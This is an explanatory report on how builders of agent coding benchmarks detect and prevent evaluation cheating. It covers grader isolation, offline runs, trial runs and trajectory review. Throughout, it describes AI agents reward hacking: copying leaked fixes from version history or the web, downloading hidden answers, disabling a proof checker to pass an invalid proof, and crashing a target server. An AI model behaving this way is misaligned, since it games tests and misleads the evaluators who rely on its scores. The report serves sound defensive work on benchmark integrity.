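CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules that the evaluators will enforce, and no others. CAISI found two faults in its own prompt for CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on websites. The prompt told agents to use only the files provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. This put obedient agents at a disadvantage. The prompt also didn't say that agents had to use the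 specified vulnerability, and in at least 4.8% of the logs, agents succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack. The new prompt addresses both faults.

Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, complains that most people write benchmark tasks the way they write prompts, although a prompt is meant to help an agent succeed and a benchmark is meant to test whether it can. The description of the invoice bug should therefore say what the program must do, such as dating the February invoice on the last day of the month, but not which file contains the mistake. But if the tests call a function by a particular name, the description has to give that name, or the tests will reject correct repairs that use a different one.

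### Removing the answers

The invoice fix may be in the project's version history, on the web, or in a newer release of the program. Jain describes how Cursor blocked access to the first two sources in its re-runs. Its harness deletes the version history, starts a new one with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages.

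Sites that host software packages can also leak answers, because they may distribute the repaired program. Adams and colleagues caught an agent trying to download another version of the software it was supposed to repair. They therefore preinstall every package the tasks need and run the agents offline, which is also CAISI's policy for coding tests. Before releasing the finished environment, they search it for lines from the fixes and the hidden tests.

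### Protecting the grader

Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the grader in separate isolated environments, called containers. The harness copies the agent's output into the grader's container only after the agent has finished.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much this helps. They collected 419 exploits that agents had tried on three benchmarks and checked which of them each of six protective measures would have prevented. Separating the grader was by far the most effective. The exploits relied on four kinds of weakness, which let agents read protected files, change the grader's files, add extra files to the grading, or fake the source of the score. Separating the grader would have blocked each kind in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Running the agent without administrator rights would have blocked about half of the routes for the first two kinds. Cutting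 off network access would have blocked only about 2%, because most of these exploits used local files. It matters much more on SWE-bench Pro, where agents often found the fix on the web.

None of the six measures helps if the grader counts a crash as a pass or if its criteria are too weak. In one Terminal-Bench 3.0 task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. Its submission included a debugging setting that turned off Lean's final check, followed by an invalid proof. The grader ran the submission unchanged in a separate environment and gave it full marks.

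For the invoice task, the grader should start from its own clean copy of the program, accept changes only to ordinary source files, and use its own test settings. It should record a pass only if every expected test ran and succeeded.

### Trial runs and attacks

The team then tries every task with an agent that does nothing, an agent that makes random edits, and the project's own fix. The first two should fail and the last should pass. In the invented benchmark, ten tasks turn out to be faulty:

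| Trial | Unexpected result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that changes nothing | Passes 3 tasks | The tests never trigger the bug |
| Agent that makes random edits | Passes 2 other tasks | The tests check only that the program no longer crashes |
| The project's own fix | Fails 5 tasks | Some tests depend on today's date |

The team drops these ten and keeps 100. Such trials are easy to run, and Abundant AI's *Task Criteria* requires both a do-nothing run and a run of the correct solution for every task. A do-nothing run would have revealed that an empty agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

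A test that accepts the official fix may reject other correct fixes. To check, the team asks a programmer who has not seen the official fixes to repair some of the bugs from their descriptions alone. The team also runs a few real agents on the test. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in these pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. Scale Labs describes a review process in which people also read failed runs and keep a task only if the agent failed because it lacked the ability.

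Next, someone tries to pass the tests without repairing anything. Terminal-Bench 3.0's review of each task includes runs by an agent that deliberately cheats. Builders can also automate the attack, with one agent looking for exploits, another repairing the grader, and a third checking that honest solutions still pass. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports that one such project found 16% of 1,968 tasks could be hacked from the task description alone, and that it reduced the attacks' success rate on KernelBench from 62% to zero. BenchJack's repair loop worked this well only on benchmarks with sound designs, so it makes sense to separate the grader from the agent before patching individual exploits.

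BenchShield can also check a test before release. It uses only the task's files and settings to trace how information and control could pass from the agent to the score. Over five attempts, it recovered the complete route for 77% to 100% of the known exploits visible in those files, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack recovered 23% to 94%, though Zheng and colleagues ran it without the step in which it writes and tests exploits.

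### Recording what agents do

These checks show what an agent could exploit, but not what it did. In one Terminal-Bench 3.0 task, agents must group records that belong to the same telecom customer. In one run, the agent worked out the groups from the data. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public repository and converted them to the required format. Both runs got full marks with the same task files, so only a log of the agent's actions can distinguish them.

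Zheng and colleagues selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs and had people label them. They found reward hacking in 314 (69%). The 69% does not estimate how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose the trajectories for study and some exploits had been deliberately elicited. The median first attempt at reward hacking came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%. Agents often did legitimate work first, so a reviewer who reads only the beginning of a trajectory will miss much of the cheating.

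BenchShield therefore combines its check of the files with records that the harness makes during the run, such as what entered the grading and where the score came from. It gives one of four verdicts:

- The run stayed within the rules that BenchShield can check.
- The task had an opening, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- The agent used or attempted a forbidden route.
- The evidence is insufficient.

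In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield gave a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never labeled an exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest runs on exploitable tasks as cheating. A language model given only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time. The exploits were replays of known ones, so BenchShield may do worse on new ones.

The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, or $2,500 to $5,000 per model for the invented benchmark, which has 100 tasks and five runs of each. Much of the cost comes from the language models that interpret the records. The part of the check that needs no language model takes less than two minutes per run, so a team with little money could use that part on every run and have people read the records from a sample of runs.

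CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they could see the intended solution, which helped them recognise unintended ones. CAISI suggests starting with reviewers that flag too much, then refining their instructions as people check the flags.

### Cheating or a faulty test?

Suppose an agent stops the invoice program from crashing but puts the date 3 March on the February invoice, and the tests pass because they check only that an invoice exists. The pass is unearned, but the agent may have misunderstood the task. An agent that finds a leftover copy of the official fix and knowingly submits it is cheating.

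*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by researchers at Scale AI, separates these cases with three conditions. An unearned pass counts as cheating only if the trajectory shows a concrete way of bypassing the test, evidence that the agent used it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. In one example of cheating, the prompt revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent made up a constant that produced a code beginning with those characters and submitted that code. In another case, the agent made claims about a web page that the text it had retrieved did not support. That pass was unearned, but the researchers did not count it as cheating because nothing showed that those claims had earned the credit.

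The study covers 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. These are some of the results for SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Cheating | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both had many unearned passes. Better tests or clearer descriptions would prevent most of GPT-5.1 Codex's, but preventing most of Sol's required closing a leak. The sharp drop for the two newest models is harder to interpret because the models did not all have the same access to the version history and the network.

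The classification also depends on judgement, especially about what the agent knew. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories and agreed on 31. The automated judges matched their labels on all 31, but the eight on which the researchers disagreed were probably the difficult ones.

### Checking a repair

The Scale AI researchers found that it is not enough for builders to block an exploit they find, replay it to confirm that it fails, and run the official fix to confirm that it passes.

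In one SWE-bench Pro task, removing the official fix from the version history stopped the recorded exploit from working. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new runs. After that copy was deleted, further runs produced one legitimate pass, and none accessed the protected material.

In another case, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and three models had downloaded the original from different websites. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers blocked all network access. Each model then got three new attempts. Only Claude Fable 5 passed, on one of its attempts, which shows that the repaired task can still be solved without cheating.

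These are only a few tasks, and an agent that fails to find a leak in a handful of runs may find it later. Even so, running real agents again and repeating the review is a much better check than replaying the old exploit. Agents in Poolside's tests behaved similarly. After Adams and colleagues removed the version history, agents looked for solutions on GitHub, and when GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives and other code-hosting sites.

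### What the precautions cost

Cutting off the network makes a coding test less realistic, because programmers look things up online. It can also break the test. When Adams and colleagues considered blocking GitHub, they found that parts of the agent's setup and the grading needed GitHub to install software. Some tasks can't work offline, such as one that requires a video from YouTube.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps the internet open and tells agents not to look for solutions to the specific task. Its builders call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but a similar one at Poolside reduced cheating without ending it. An open network is reasonable if the task is meant to include finding and using information, but the builders then have to review trajectories. The invented benchmark is meant to measure debugging, so its team accepts the loss of realism.

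Another option is private software, whose fixes are not on the web. Jain prefers this approach because agents can keep their usual tools. Epoch AI describes one such test, CursorBench, which Cursor built from real sessions with its own product. Cursor publishes the scores, but outsiders can't check the private tasks for faulty tests. Cursor also makes one of the models it compares.

As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish trajectories for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. Outsiders have already used public trajectories from SWE-bench to check how much the ranking was affected after someone discovered that agents could read fixes in the version history.

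Repairs also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. For the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside removed leaked version histories from all the affected benchmarks, ran each benchmark four times and averaged the results. It then checked for cheating with a language-model judge and manual review, and found no significant amount. Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, while a version still in training had scored roughly 64% when the leaked histories were available.

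This score for Laguna is more credible, but the report compares it with scores published by other developers, 52.6% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 50.9% for Qwen3.5. If those developers used the unrepaired benchmark, leaks may explain some or all of the difference. Poolside had a sensible reason for using published scores, since its own setup might have put rival models at a disadvantage. For a fair comparison, one evaluator would need to run every model on the repaired tasks, with a setup that suits each.

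Terminal-Bench 3.0 limits the damage from flawed tasks by numbering each version of a task and saving the agents' output. If a repair changes only the tests, the builders can regrade the saved output. If it removes a leaked answer, they need to run the agents again, because the old output may contain the copied solution.

Tests that catch more wrong repairs may also reject more correct ones. So whenever the team tightens the tests, the programmer who repairs bugs without seeing the official fixes should check again whether correct repairs pass.

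### Counting the runs with cheating

Suppose the team releases its benchmark and an agent passes 70 of the 100 tasks. The trajectories show that it solved 40 honestly and passed 30 by copying fixes from a folder the team had overlooked. The team deletes the folder and reruns all 100 tasks. This time the agent solves 64, including 24 of the 30 it had cheated on.

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Calculation | Score |
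|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 / 70 | 57% |
| Close the opening and run everything again | 64 / 100 | 64% |

Counting the runs in which the agent cheated as failures understates its ability by 24 points, because the agent could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 73.0% when Cursor closed the openings, but would have scored about 32% if Cursor had left them open and counted passes with a retrieved fix as failures.

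The team should rerun all 100 tasks, not just the 30 where the agent cheated. Some agents cheat only after an honest attempt fails, so rerunning only those 30 would give them a second honest attempt just at tasks they had already failed.

How cheating is counted can also reverse a ranking. In the Scale AI study, Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 39 of them by cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 36, 4 of them by cheating. Fable 5 leads by 74% to 51% if cheating counts as a pass, and Fable 5.1 leads by 46% to 19% if it counts as a failure. Without new runs in the same closed environment, nobody can tell which model is better at repairing bugs. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

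Counting cheating as failure still makes sense for a public ranking, since it removes the reward for cheating. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 team requires trajectories for all passing runs and gives a score of zero to any run in which the model reward hacked. If the people who submit an agent cheat, the team removes the whole submission. One company, for example, had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program. CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating if they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures if they are common.

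To measure how much an opening inflated a score, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

G = S(with shortcut) − S(without shortcut)

For the invented benchmark, G is 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06, even though the agent cheated on 30 tasks. Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if there is evidence that the shortcut was available, that the run used it, and that it affected the grade. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents has not inflated its score. They also count shortcuts that break no rule. For example, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting procedure earned full marks by reproducing a published design known to be optimal, which didn't show that it could design one itself.

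### Reporting more than one number

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) leave the original score unchanged and report four checks beside it. They grade the saved output again, trace where the values in the answer came from, compare the agent's final report with what happened, and run the task five times to see whether the result changes. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, and on Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 did.

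Not all of the other passes were cheating. On Terminal-Bench, the most common problem was that the result changed between runs, which can happen with an agent that doesn't cheat. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent still needs to know about this, because an agent that solves a task with probability 0.8 each time will succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Combining the four checks into a single "trusted" percentage hides which checks the passes failed, and Sediqin and colleagues also report each check separately.

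A score needs a margin of error as well. With 64 passes in 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 73%, so a system that scores 60% may be just as good. A cheating rate also needs a margin of error, even when reviewers find no cheating. They found none in the 96 SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed, but the interval for its cheating rate on those tasks still extends to 3.85%.

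A reader of a published score can ask:

- What ability is the test supposed to measure, and which means did the prompt forbid?
- Could the agent reach the internet, the version history or the grader's files?
- What do an agent that does nothing and a known correct solution score?
- Who tried to break the test before its release, and did new agents try the tasks after each repair?
- Who reviewed the trajectories, how many did they read, and how often does their method miss cheating or flag honest work?
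- Did runs with cheating count as passes or failures, and what did the model score when the evaluators closed the opening?
- Did the compared models face the same version of the test under the same conditions, or do some scores come from their developers?
- How many times did each model attempt each task, and how much did the results vary?
- Can anyone outside the company inspect at least some of the tasks and trajectories?
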